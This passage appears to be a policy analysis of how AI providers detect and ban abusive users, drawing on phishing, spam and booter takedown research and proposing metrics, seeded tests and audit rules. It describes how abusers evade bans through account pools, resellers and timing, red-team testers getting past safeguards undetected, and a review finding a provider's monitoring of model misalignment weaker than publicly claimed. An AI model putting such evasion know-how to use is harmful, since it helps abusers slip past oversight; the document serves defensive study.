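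Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours, apparently because the ban had been a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, treats the restoration as confirming that the ban was a mistake. But Molina's complaint had attracted wide attention by then, and Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without that attention. Some other users said they had been waiting months for an answer to the same form.

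A similar case rests on weaker evidence, an anonymous post from April 2026. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, by alpinisme, describes a ban on about 70 people at an agricultural technology company, which had heard nothing after a day and a half. The company's API keys still worked, but its administrators could no longer see the usage or the bills. If this is accurate, the ban locked out honest employees but would not have stopped an intruder with one of the keys, and it would have made the intruder's activity harder for the company to notice.

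Identity checks can also cause wrongful bans. In October 2026, several people said they had lost their Claude accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying customer who said he lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's policy restricts where people can use its products but doesn't mention citizenship, so a ban based only on a passport would be wrongful.

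The cause is still uncertain. Anthropic hadn't commented when Meduza published its article, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though China isn't a supported country either. A user in Georgia shared a letter saying that automated systems had found many signs of violations and that staff had confirmed them. If the bans came within moments of the upload, the staff review must have been very quick or happened before it.

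### What an appeal can repair

An appeal helps most when the user knows what caused the ban. A company told only that it broke the usage policy has to guess which employee, key or request to investigate. Providers have a reason to be vague, since abusers can also learn from a precise explanation what to avoid. But providers could still tell a company which of its accounts prompted the ban without explaining how they flagged it.

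OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company may tell users why it acted and will reverse an action if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI's 2024 report says a person reviews appeals against account closures. In the EU, the DSA gives people a way to challenge some decisions outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes this as an alternative to appealing to the platform or going to court. That report concerns social media, however, and someone banned for private use of an AI model may not have the same right.

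A customer whose work depends on a model may miss a deadline or move to a competitor before a successful appeal restores the account. Quick decisions therefore matter, but Anthropic's 398,000 appeals average about 2,200 a day, and each careful review takes a person away from new cases.

### Slower access, short suspensions and permanent bans

A provider that isn't yet sure a ban is justified can use a measure that is easier to undo, such as throttling, which limits how many requests an account can make. When Microsoft found violations of the rules for its Copilot search features, it could limit a user to logged-out access, which had the same functions but shorter conversations. For Image Creator, it could suspend image generation without closing the rest of the account.

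| Measure | Effect on an abuser | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows work that needs many requests, but barely affects someone who needs a few answers | Slower work, with access to the account and its history |
| Short suspension | Stops this account during review, unless the abuser has another | Hours or days of lost work |
| Permanent ban | Forces the abuser to replace the account | Loss of the account unless an appeal succeeds |

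Throttling a pool of accounts works best when each account is busy. A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic by about 88%, but would have done little against a pool with fewer exchanges per account.

A short suspension suits cases where the next few hours could bring serious harm and the provider can review the evidence quickly. But even a short suspension can do damage, as when Belo's 15-hour ban interrupted the work of a whole company. Letting suspended users export their old conversations would reduce the damage, and one person Meduza described could still do this after his ban.

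Permanent bans make more sense than suspensions once the provider is confident that a user is abusing the service, because an abuser can wait out a suspension. But a wrongful permanent ban does more harm to an honest user as identity checks improve. Someone wrongly banned from an account that requires only an email address can open another in minutes, whereas if the provider links the ban to their passport, an appeal may be their only way back.

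## What faster takedowns achieved on other online services

AI providers publish too little to show how much harm a faster ban prevents. Researchers have measured this more directly for phishing sites, spam accounts and websites that sell cyberattacks, because outsiders can see at least part of the abuse. The people who run these sites and accounts also try to come back after a takedown, as banned AI users do. But someone who misuses an AI model can finish in private, without having to reach the public as a phishing site or spam account does.

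### How long phishing sites survive

A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted company to collect visitors' passwords. The bank, or a company it hires, tries to persuade the site's host to remove it. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites reported over eight weeks and checked twice an hour whether each was still online. The sites lasted 62 hours on average, but the median was only 20 hours because a minority stayed up much longer, including one that lasted over 17 weeks.

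The researchers timed each removal from when someone reported the site, so these figures resemble response times and leave out the period before anyone noticed the site. They also exclude sites that were already gone when the researchers first checked, which makes removal look slower than it was.

To estimate the harm, Moore and Clayton used visitor statistics that 20 phishing sites had left open to the public. They also found 414 sets of personal details that phishers had stored where others could read them, though about half were obvious fakes. They concluded that a site fooled about 18 people if its host removed it within a day of the report, and another eight for each further day. Removing a site after one day instead of the average 62 hours would have cut the number of victims per site from about 30 to 18.

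That estimate counts victims per site, not per phisher. A phisher who loses one site and immediately opens another may fool just as many people, so the overall benefit of faster removal was probably smaller than estimated. Measuring AI account bans by the harm each closed account had done would have the same problem.

Removing phishing sites late was still worthwhile. Threatpost quotes a later finding that spam was still promoting around 60% of the phishing sites that remained online after a month.

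### Pools, newcomers and sharing

One gang accounted for about half of the phishing reports in Moore and Clayton's study. It ran its sites on a shared pool of hijacked computers, so when a host removed one computer, the gang's web addresses led visitors to another. In a newer version of this setup, the gang kept switching each address between many more computers.

| Kind of phishing site | Addresses or sites | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
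|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| The gang's shared pool | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| The gang's newer version | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |

One gang ran its sites on a pool of computers and added new ones about as fast as hosting providers removed them. All its sites failed together only once in eight weeks, when the servers that directed visitors to the right computer stopped working. A payment method, or anything else that a whole pool of AI accounts depends on, may be a similarly good target.

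Inexperienced companies responded more slowly. Phishing sites began appearing on one Italian free hosting service in April 2007, but the service removed none until early May. After that, it removed them much faster. Moore and Clayton saw a similar delay when the gang began buying web addresses in Hong Kong and China. New AI providers may well be slow at first too, which would give abusers a reason to seek them out.

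Phishing research also offers a rare measurement of how much sharing information could speed up takedowns. CircleID (2008) reports a second study by Moore and Clayton, which found that sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them did not know about them, and two days longer on average when the company learned of them later than someone else did. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a blog by Cambridge security researchers, blames removal companies for refusing to share their lists with one another.

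AI providers might gain about as much by warning each other. But a phishing site's address is easier to share than details of an AI user, because it is public and doesn't identify a customer.

### How many victims come before detection

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the period before detection, which Moore and Clayton's figures leave out. They worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, so the company's records showed when people visited these pages. Over a year, the researchers recorded visits to more than 400,000 phishing addresses and matched some of these visits to customers whose accounts criminals later broke into or used for fraud.

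The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first visit. By then 63% of victims had already visited, so even an instant response to detection would have come too late for them.

Browser warnings worked fairly quickly once a service had detected an attack. Within two hours, the attack was less than half as effective as just before detection. If AI misuse followed the same pattern, providers would gain more from detecting abuse earlier than from closing accounts a few minutes faster.

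The harm was also very concentrated. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of visits by known customers, and one campaign lasted 259 days. A service can therefore take down most attacks quickly and still see a lot of harm, because the few it misses may cause more than all the others together. The same is probably true of AI misuse, where one long intrusion can do more damage than thousands of spam requests.

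These results come from phishing against one company, and the method covered only about 39% of the known site names used against it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that most of the phishing sites they examined did not rely on material hosted by the company they imitated. The attacks that Oest and colleagues could see may therefore differ from the rest.

The first fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.2 days after a customer visited the phishing page, so the company could sometimes still protect customers who had already given away their passwords. To help it do this, the researchers told the company about tens of thousands of these visits. An AI provider can likewise warn organisations whose passwords an intruder has stolen, but a warning can't recover a database that the intruder has already copied.

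AI providers have some advantages over the companies that fight phishing. They usually hold a record of every request, unless the customer has zero data retention, and they can close an account without persuading anyone else. But every phishing email goes to someone who might report it, whereas people outside an AI provider may not notice that a user has written malicious software until it is used in an attack. Once misuse is detected, closing an AI account should therefore take less time than taking down a phishing site, but detecting the misuse could take more time or less.

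### How soon Twitter suspended spammers

Bans on Twitter spammers are closer to bans on AI users, because the company controlled the accounts. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Kurt Thomas, Grier, Paxson and Song, 2011) examined 1.8 billion tweets containing links, sent by 32.9 million accounts over seven months. Twitter had suspended 1.1 million of those accounts, and 93 of the 100 suspended accounts that the researchers checked by hand belonged to spammers.

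About 77% of the suspended Twitter accounts lasted no more than a day after their first tweet, and 92% no more than three days. The researchers measured from the first tweet to the last one they had collected, and assumed Twitter suspended the account right after that. If a spammer stopped tweeting on the first day and Twitter acted a week later, the account would still count as suspended within a day.

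The figures also leave out the spammers Twitter missed. *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013), a dissertation that includes the study, describes a check of 200 accounts that were still active. Twelve clearly belonged to spammers, which suggests that Twitter had caught only about 37% of spam accounts. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from roughly a quarter to a little over half. If the share was 37%, Twitter suspended only about 28% of all spam accounts within a day of their first tweet, compared with 77% of those it caught.

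Figures on banned AI users have the same gap. Filling it would require searching a random sample of accounts that are still open. Thomas could do this because tweets were public, but only the provider or an auditor with access to its records could search private conversations.

Accounts that lasted longer did not always send more spam. One group lasted a median of three days and sent a median of 98 tweets, while another had medians of seven days and 97 tweets. Judged by access time alone, the second group would look more than twice as harmful. For AI misuse that needs many requests, the number of requests an abuser makes before the ban may be a better guide to harm than the number of days.

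Fast suspension made it hard for spammers to build an audience. About 89% of the suspended accounts had fewer than ten followers, so many spammers sent unwanted messages to strangers instead. But they could still run large campaigns by using many accounts. Five campaigns used about 145,000 accounts to send 22% of the spam in the sample, and some lasted for months. The largest used more than 124,000 accounts to send 14.5 million tweets, or about 117 per account. Some spammers also kept accounts in reserve, since 12% of the accounts sat unused for more than a week before their first tweet.

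Repeated bans work better against people who need followers. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, a study of the group's English-speaking supporters between June and October 2015, found that suspensions kept the network from growing and greatly reduced the reach of users whom Twitter suspended repeatedly. A propagandist who opens a new account has to find an audience again. An AI user has no followers to lose, so someone who is banned loses little beyond the price of a new account and any unsaved work.

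### What happened after a mass ban

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how bans affect the supply of replacement accounts. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought about 121,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The median price was four cents per account, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

The researchers used their purchases to identify several million other accounts that the same sellers had probably registered in the previous year. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had created, including accounts that nobody had used for spam yet.

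The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One seller said all sellers had lost their stock, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% were already suspended.

Neither prices nor delivery times rose appreciably, but the cost of a working account temporarily increased by a large amount. Accounts sold for four cents each and only one in ten worked, so a working account cost 40 cents. Two weeks later it cost about nine cents. These figures assume that sellers charged the median price and gave no refunds or replacements. As with resold AI access, the advertised price can be a poor guide to what abusers pay.

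Sellers recovered part of their business within two weeks because they could still register new accounts. Thomas and colleagues therefore concluded that, for lasting disruption, Twitter would have to make registration more expensive and detect fake accounts as they are created. An AI provider can similarly search for unused accounts that belong to the same seller, but it cannot find stolen keys this way.

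Even a tenfold increase in the cost of accounts might not have stopped the largest spammers. The 27 sellers earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts, while Thomas and colleagues put the revenue from spam and fake antivirus software in the tens of millions of dollars. If accounts are only a small part of an abuser's costs, bans have to make them much more expensive to make the abuse unprofitable.

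The mass ban apparently harmed few honest users. Users appealed only 0.08% of the suspensions, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be from fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's appeal rate of 3.5% is far higher, which suggests its bans more often affected people who wanted their accounts back. However, many of the Twitter accounts had not yet been sold, so they had no user to appeal.

### What verification adds to the price

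Some of the same sellers advertised accounts on other services. A Facebook account cost about 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it, at least four times as much. Thomas and colleagues had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't check whether the other accounts were genuine.

Sellers advertised phone-verified Google accounts for as little as three cents, although bulk phone verification usually cost 10 to 15 cents. Either some of these offers were scams or some sellers had found a cheaper way to pass the check. A provider that introduces verification therefore can't be sure how much it adds to an abuser's costs.

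The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of verified fake accounts by platform and country, which can help explain why a price has changed. If one platform's accounts become more expensive in every country, the platform has probably improved its checks. Phone numbers may have become harder to get in a country where prices rise across all platforms.

The price of a verified AI account would be easier to interpret than the price of resold access, which also depends on how much the customer gets to use the model. But the account's price would still be a poor indicator of how long the account survives.

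### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Customers need no technical skill, and many are teenagers and gamers. Police have repeatedly seized these sites' web addresses, and the seizures provide evidence about what happens when authorities disrupt many illegal services at once.

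*DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the seizure of 15 booter domains. The researchers compared attack traffic over 122 days, before and after the seizure. One booter had registered a spare domain in advance, and three days after the seizure the spare was among the world's million most popular websites.

The seizure did not help victims. Many other booters remained available, and the police had taken only the websites where customers placed orders. The machines that booters misused to send attack traffic were probably still online.

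AI providers are in a stronger position here because an AI reseller needs the provider's model to serve its customers. The provider can cut off access to the model and doesn't have to rely on closing the reseller's website. This advantage disappears if the reseller switches to an open-weight model, although its customers may then notice worse results.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined a more recent international operation against booters. It combined records of visits to seized websites with millions of attack records and conversations on forums and Telegram. Using several sources matters because a seized site can lose its visitors while the number of attacks stays the same, if customers go elsewhere. A similar study of bans on AI resellers would need figures on both resold traffic and harmful use.

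In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), some of the same researchers want such operations to keep the market from feeling stable, but don't expect them to eliminate it. They would consider it a success if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and gamers and served only more committed criminals.

AI bans could plausibly have the same effect, but that would achieve less if the committed abusers are also the ones who can do the most harm with a model. A typical booter attack is a bored teenager knocking a game server offline, so stopping the teenager prevents the attack. Keeping that teenager off an AI service would do nothing to stop an espionage group.

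### Speed, recurrence and price

Faster takedowns helped most when they came before most of the harm was done. This meant acting within the first nine hours of the average phishing attack, and acting on fake Twitter accounts before spammers used them. Later takedowns still prevented further harm, but less of it if the abuser could start again elsewhere.

How quickly abusers returned depended largely on what they had prepared. The phishing gang had other computers ready, and the booter had a spare address. Twitter's account sellers were disrupted for longer because the ban removed most of their stock, and more than half of the accounts they sold two weeks later still didn't work. An AI provider that finds all of a reseller's accounts and closes them at once will probably disrupt the reseller for longer than one that bans accounts as it notices them, but perhaps only by a few weeks.

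The evidence on price is more limited, because it comes from one mass ban and from advertisements that nobody could fully check. The ban briefly made working accounts more expensive, although the advertised price did not change. Prices were much higher while phone verification was required. Permanent obstacles to registration therefore seem more likely than occasional mass bans to keep replacement accounts expensive.

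## Figures that would make the control measurable

Researchers could measure takedowns of phishing sites and spam accounts because much of the abuse was public. AI providers hold nearly all the records of misuse of their models, so outsiders depend on what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI give no detection or response times on their transparency pages.

Six figures would fill most of the gap:

| Figure | Formula | Who could check it |
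|---|---|---|
| Access time, by type of harm | Time of cut-off − time of first abusive request (median and 90th percentile) | An auditor with the provider's logs |
| Completion share | Harmful jobs finished before the cut-off ÷ harmful jobs found | An auditor, with help from victims and police |
| Return share and re-entry time | Banned people back within 30 days ÷ all banned people; time of return − time of cut-off | An auditor, or testers who try to return |
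| Replacement cost | Money spent on accounts ÷ accounts that work | Researchers who buy accounts with the provider's permission |
| Key revocation time | Time the key stops working − time someone reports the leak | Anyone who plants their own keys |
| Wrongful-ban rate | Wrongful bans in a random sample ÷ bans in the sample | An independent reviewer who can see the evidence |

### How long abusers had, and what they finished

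The median access time shows how long a typical detected abuser keeps an account or key. The 90th percentile, which only one case in ten exceeds, matters at least as much, because a few long campaigns may do most of the harm. Both figures are also less sensitive to incomplete logs than an average is. A provider that deletes traffic after 30 days may know only that a campaign lasted at least that long, so it can't calculate an average. It can still calculate the exact median if fewer than half the cases reach the 30-day limit, and the exact 90th percentile if fewer than a tenth do.

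Providers need to report access times separately for fraud, hacking and dangerous biology. Otherwise a wave of quickly banned spammers would lower the overall median even if the provider caught hackers no sooner than before.

A careless investigation can also make access times look shorter. Someone who stops at the first obvious violation will date the start of the abuse later than someone who reads the account's whole history. An auditor could check for this by independently dating the start of the abuse in a sample of cases.

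Access time alone doesn't show whether the cut-off came soon enough to matter, so the completion share is also useful. Suppose a provider finds 40 attempted intrusions. In 28 of them the intruder copied the victim's data before the cut-off, in seven the cut-off came first, and in five nobody knows which came first. The completion share is then between 70% and 83%, and the provider should publish that range instead of counting the unknown cases as intrusions stopped in time.

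The completion share can make bans look more effective than they are, because an abuser who loses access may finish the job with another model. It also depends on what counts as a job. If a provider counted every amateur who asked one question about hacking as an interrupted intrusion, its completion share would be very low. Victims and police can help an auditor check the figure, since their records sometimes show when the data was stolen. Where the answer itself is the harm, the share of requests that the provider blocks is more informative.

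### How easily abusers come back

The return share shows whether a ban keeps people out or only interrupts them. Suppose a provider bans 200 people and finds 80 of them back within 30 days, including 50 within a day. The return share is 40%, and the median re-entry time for those 80 is under a day. Reporting only the median would make bans look almost useless, because it leaves out the 120 people the provider didn't see again that month. The return share alone would hide how quickly the determined abusers got back in. The provider could avoid both problems by giving the share who had returned after one day, a week and a month.

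These figures should count people instead of accounts. The provider must link accounts to do this, and the return share's reliance on that linking is its main weakness. The return share will rise if the provider gets better at linking accounts, because it will find more returning abusers, and will fall if abusers get better at hiding or buy access from a reseller. An auditor could compare the figure with the results of authorised testers who try to return after a ban, since their identities are known.

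Replacement cost is easier for outsiders to measure. Suppose researchers buy 100 accounts for $12 each and 60 of them work on delivery. Each working account then costs $20. If those 60 last a combined 300 days before the provider closes them, each day of access costs $4. The cost per day is more useful, because a provider can raise it by closing accounts sooner, even if sellers don't change their prices.

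Buying accounts gives money to the people who sell them, so researchers should buy no more than they need. Clymer and colleagues accept a similar compromise in their safety case, where the imaginary provider buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. A provider could likewise treat a fall in account prices as a warning. The Cambridge index of fake-account prices would help it tell whether other platforms' accounts had become cheaper too.

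The price researchers pay can overstate or understate the replacement cost. Sellers may cheat an unfamiliar buyer, while a large reseller probably gets a discount. Replacement cost also doesn't measure how well a provider deals with stolen keys.

### Leaked keys

The time a provider takes to revoke a leaked key shows how fast it acts when it doesn't have to judge anyone's behaviour. This time should be measured from when the provider receives a report or its own software finds the leak. Keys that still work after 30 days must be recorded as "more than 30 days", because leaving them out would remove the slowest cases.

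The study of leaked keys by Demir and colleagues shows that outsiders can make most of these measurements. But its daily checks could not distinguish a revocation within seconds from one within hours, and its results mostly reflect how website owners responded to the researchers' emails. To test a provider, someone would have to plant a key from their own account, report it to the provider and try it every minute or so.

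The provider should count each key once, however many websites it appears on. Demir and colleagues found 283 working AWS keys on 4,693 websites, and a single key in a widely shared script could account for most of a count by website. Keys also differ greatly in how much they give access to. The 119 working GitHub credentials in the study gave access to 9,720 code repositories, and one credential alone could open 3,496 of them. A short median revocation time would not be reassuring if that credential was among the slowest to be revoked.

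Companies that issue web certificates work to deadlines of this kind. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website, and it becomes dangerous if someone steals its private key. The industry's rules give the issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence of such a theft, and five days for many less urgent faults. When someone reports a problem, the period runs from when the issuer receives the report to when it publishes the revocation. AI providers could measure their response to leaked keys the same way, though 24 hours would be far too long because strangers may try a leaked key within minutes.

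### Wrongful bans

A provider could estimate its rate of wrongful bans by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of bans. Unlike appeal figures, the sample would include people who never appealed. If the reviewer judged 20 of 1,000 bans wrongful, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. For Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, that would mean roughly 150,000 to 350,000 wrongful bans, a much narrower range than the 42,000 to 1.2 million estimated from appeal figures alone.

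At half an hour per case, the review would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Bans for dangerous misuse need their own sample. They probably have the highest error rate, but if they make up one ban in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about one.

The result depends on the reviewer's judgment and on the evidence the provider has kept. A reviewer who knows that every account under review was banned may be inclined to agree with the bans. The provider could reduce this bias by including some accounts that it flagged but left open, without telling the reviewer which they are. Under zero data retention there may be no conversations to review, and those bans should count as unresolved instead of correct.

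### Abusers missing from the averages

Access time, completion share and return share all leave out abusers whom the provider never caught. This is the most serious statistical problem with the proposal, because poor detection can make a provider look better. Suppose a provider catches 100 abusers in a quarter, all within a few weeks. It then introduces a better detector, which also finds 50 people who had been abusing its model for 60 days. Its detection has improved, but the 90th percentile of its published access times rises to 60 days, and the median rises to the old 75th percentile.

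One remedy is to search old logs again whenever a new detection method becomes available, and to revise the earlier figures. If a provider banned 300 abusers in the spring and a later search finds another 100 who were active then, it had caught at most 75% of them at the time:

share caught at the time ≤ caught at the time ÷ (caught at the time + found later)

The true share is probably lower, because the new method will miss some people too. Government statisticians routinely revise economic figures this way, and readers learn to treat the first estimate as provisional. A provider that published its revisions would also show how much each new detector had added.

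The search can only go back as far as the logs do, so with 30 days of retention, a detector introduced in July can't find someone who stopped in May.

AI providers could also sample ordinary traffic at random. YouTube does this to estimate its violative view rate, the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. When YouTube first published the rate in 2021, it was 0.16 to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Because the sample comes from everything people watch, it includes videos that YouTube's detectors missed.

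An AI provider could estimate the share of requests that are abusive in the same way, but this works only for common kinds of abuse. If one request in a million is dangerous, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If the provider found none, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below three in 100,000, which would allow up to 30,000 dangerous requests a day on a service that receives a billion. Many dangerous projects also look harmless one request at a time, so reviewers would have to sample whole accounts, which takes longer and intrudes more on users.

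### Seeded tests

A seeded test makes rare and serious abuse easier to study. Authorised testers open accounts or plant keys, imitate an abuser and time the provider's response. They know when the abuse began and whether the provider noticed it, the two facts most often missing from case reports.

Suppose testers operate 50 accounts and the provider catches 30 of them within a week. The weekly catch rate is 60%. With only 50 accounts, chance alone could make the result several points too high or too low, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The catches might be spread over the week like this:

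| By the end of | Accounts caught | Share of the 30 caught | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 12 | 40% | 24% |
| Day 2 | 18 | 60% | 36% |
| Day 4 | 24 | 80% | 48% |
| Day 5 | 26 | 87% | 52% |
| Day 7 | 30 | 100% | 60% |

A provider that looked only at the 30 accounts it caught would report a median of less than two days. Across all 50, the median falls on the fifth day. The difference is larger at the 90th percentile, which falls within the week for the accounts caught, but for all 50 the testers can say only that it is longer than a week. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their standard methods would work here too.

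The provider can also use the catch rate to estimate roughly how many real abusers it missed. If it caught 300 real abusers in the same way and its catch rate was 60%, there were about 500 in total, so it missed about 200. The confidence interval for the catch rate puts the total between about 415 and 650. This assumes that real abusers are as easy to catch as the testers. Careful ones are probably harder to catch, which would make the true total higher.

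Testers have to imitate several kinds of abuser, from careless beginners to groups that spread their work over many accounts. Fifty accounts running the same script would be little better than one, since a detector that recognised the script would probably catch them all. Even with varied accounts, estimating the share caught to within about five percentage points would take about 370 of them.

A stolen key is the hardest case to imitate, but a business customer could volunteer for a test. Testers would use one of its keys while its staff worked as usual, and the provider would have to detect the testers' activity among the legitimate traffic. The customer's managers would need to agree in advance, and the testers would have to pay for their own usage.

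Clymer and colleagues describe several precautions for red teams that would also suit seeded tests. Their hypothetical provider pays testers large sums for getting past the safeguards undetected and makes sure they have no competing interest, such as shares in the company. Apart from routine patching, it doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' requests, because the safeguards might then learn to recognise the testers instead of abusers. The researchers also recommend that developers rehearse their response to new threats before releasing a model. A seeded test would show whether staff respond as quickly when they don't know it is a rehearsal.

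A few people at the provider would still have to know about the test, so that nobody reports a tester to the police. The tasks should be realistic enough to trigger the detectors, but the answers must be harmless. For hacking, testers could attack computers they own. Biology is harder, because a request that looks dangerous enough to test the detectors might produce a dangerous answer. The provider could have the model return a dummy answer to the testers' accounts, as long as the people and software monitoring those accounts can't distinguish it from a real one.

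### Objections to publishing the figures

Abusers could use published figures on how long accounts keep access to plan their work. Someone who learns that the provider usually takes five days to catch abusers could try to finish in three. The risk is greatest with newcomers and with figures about a narrow type of abuse. It is smaller with large resellers, which can work out how long accounts last from the thousands they hold. To reduce this risk, a provider could publish broad ranges, such as "one to seven days", and wait six months before releasing them. It could also keep the results for individual detectors secret, since an abuser would gain most from knowing which behaviour goes unnoticed.

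An objection that is harder to answer is that a target for access time would encourage hasty bans. A strict deadline for revoking web certificates caused disruption in July 2024, when the certificate company DigiCert found a fault in how it had checked who controlled some websites. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke more than 83,000 certificates, and some customers couldn't replace theirs in time. One obtained a court order to stop the revocation, and DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances several more days.

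Publishing the wrongful-ban rate next to the access time for the same type of harm would expose hasty bans but not prevent them. It would be wiser to publish access times for a year or two before setting a target. Leaked keys are an exception, since the provider can revoke them without accusing the owner of anything.

Searching old logs raises a privacy problem that presenting the figures differently can't solve. A user who accepted one kind of monitoring in January may not expect a much more powerful detector to scan the same conversations in July. It would help if software searched the traffic without staff being able to read it, as in the newer schemes from OpenAI and Anthropic. But keeping logs longer would still expose everyone's conversations to theft and government requests. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026.

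A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping the traffic of a random 1% of accounts for a year and deleting the rest on the usual schedule. That sample would be large enough to estimate how much common abuse the provider missed, but too small for rare abuse. If 200 dangerous users had escaped notice, it would contain about two of them. Seeded tests are better for rare abuse, partly because they don't require anyone to read honest users' conversations.

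Some of the remaining information is too sensitive to publish even in ranges, but an outside reviewer could see it in confidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models this way. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this without seeing the examples.

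That review covered misbehavior by models, but the same arrangement could work for bans on customers who misuse them. Its weakness is that the company controls what the public sees. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For bans, the provider and the auditor could agree beforehand on which figures to publish, so that the provider couldn't drop one because it was embarrassing.

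### What current rules require

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires providers to report how quickly they detect abusers or cut them off. They do set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
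| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

These deadlines govern when a provider must notify the government, not when it must cut off an abuser's access. Suppose an abuser starts on 1 March, and the provider recognises a reportable incident on 22 March and notifies Illinois on 24 March. The provider has met the deadline even if the abuser kept the account until April.

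The reports contain too little for anyone to reconstruct the missing times, because a single incident date can't show how long the abuse lasted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, lists the same three items for New York, plus whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

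Most misuse would never lead to a report. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), misuse generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified even with much greater damage, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Illinois uses the same definitions. The reports would also mainly cover failures, because a provider that bans an abuser in time to prevent a catastrophe has nothing to report. Even complete reports therefore couldn't show what share of dangerous abusers a provider stops.

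The public will see little of what the authorities receive. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2029. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials compare cases but wouldn't give outsiders any figures.

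The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering the right information. Incident reports under the code should include the incident's start and end dates and the company's response. An official could sometimes work out the access time from these details, but the harm may start long after the first abusive request. The median times in Digital Services Act reports have a similar gap.

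Official guidance on misuse is no more specific about time. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published draft guidance that recommended monitoring for misuse after release and responding to it. The guidance doesn't appear to set any times for doing so. Under the UK institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues follow, developers state which abusers they want to stop, describe their safeguards, test them and argue from the results that the safeguards are sufficient. Developers could include access time in these tests, but the principles don't require it.

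Regulators could close part of the gap by adding the dates of the first abusive request and of the access cut-off to the incident form. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that New York's law gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may be able to require the dates for incidents the law already covers, but including ordinary fraud and hacking would probably take new legislation.

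### Audits

Illinois will require something closer to an independent check. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the law's safety requirements, including their own published safety frameworks. The auditor may see unredacted material but can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

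Developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to cut off dangerous users within a day of recognising them, the auditor would have to check whether it had kept the promise. Breaking it could cost the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audits and penalties also give developers a good reason to leave such promises out.

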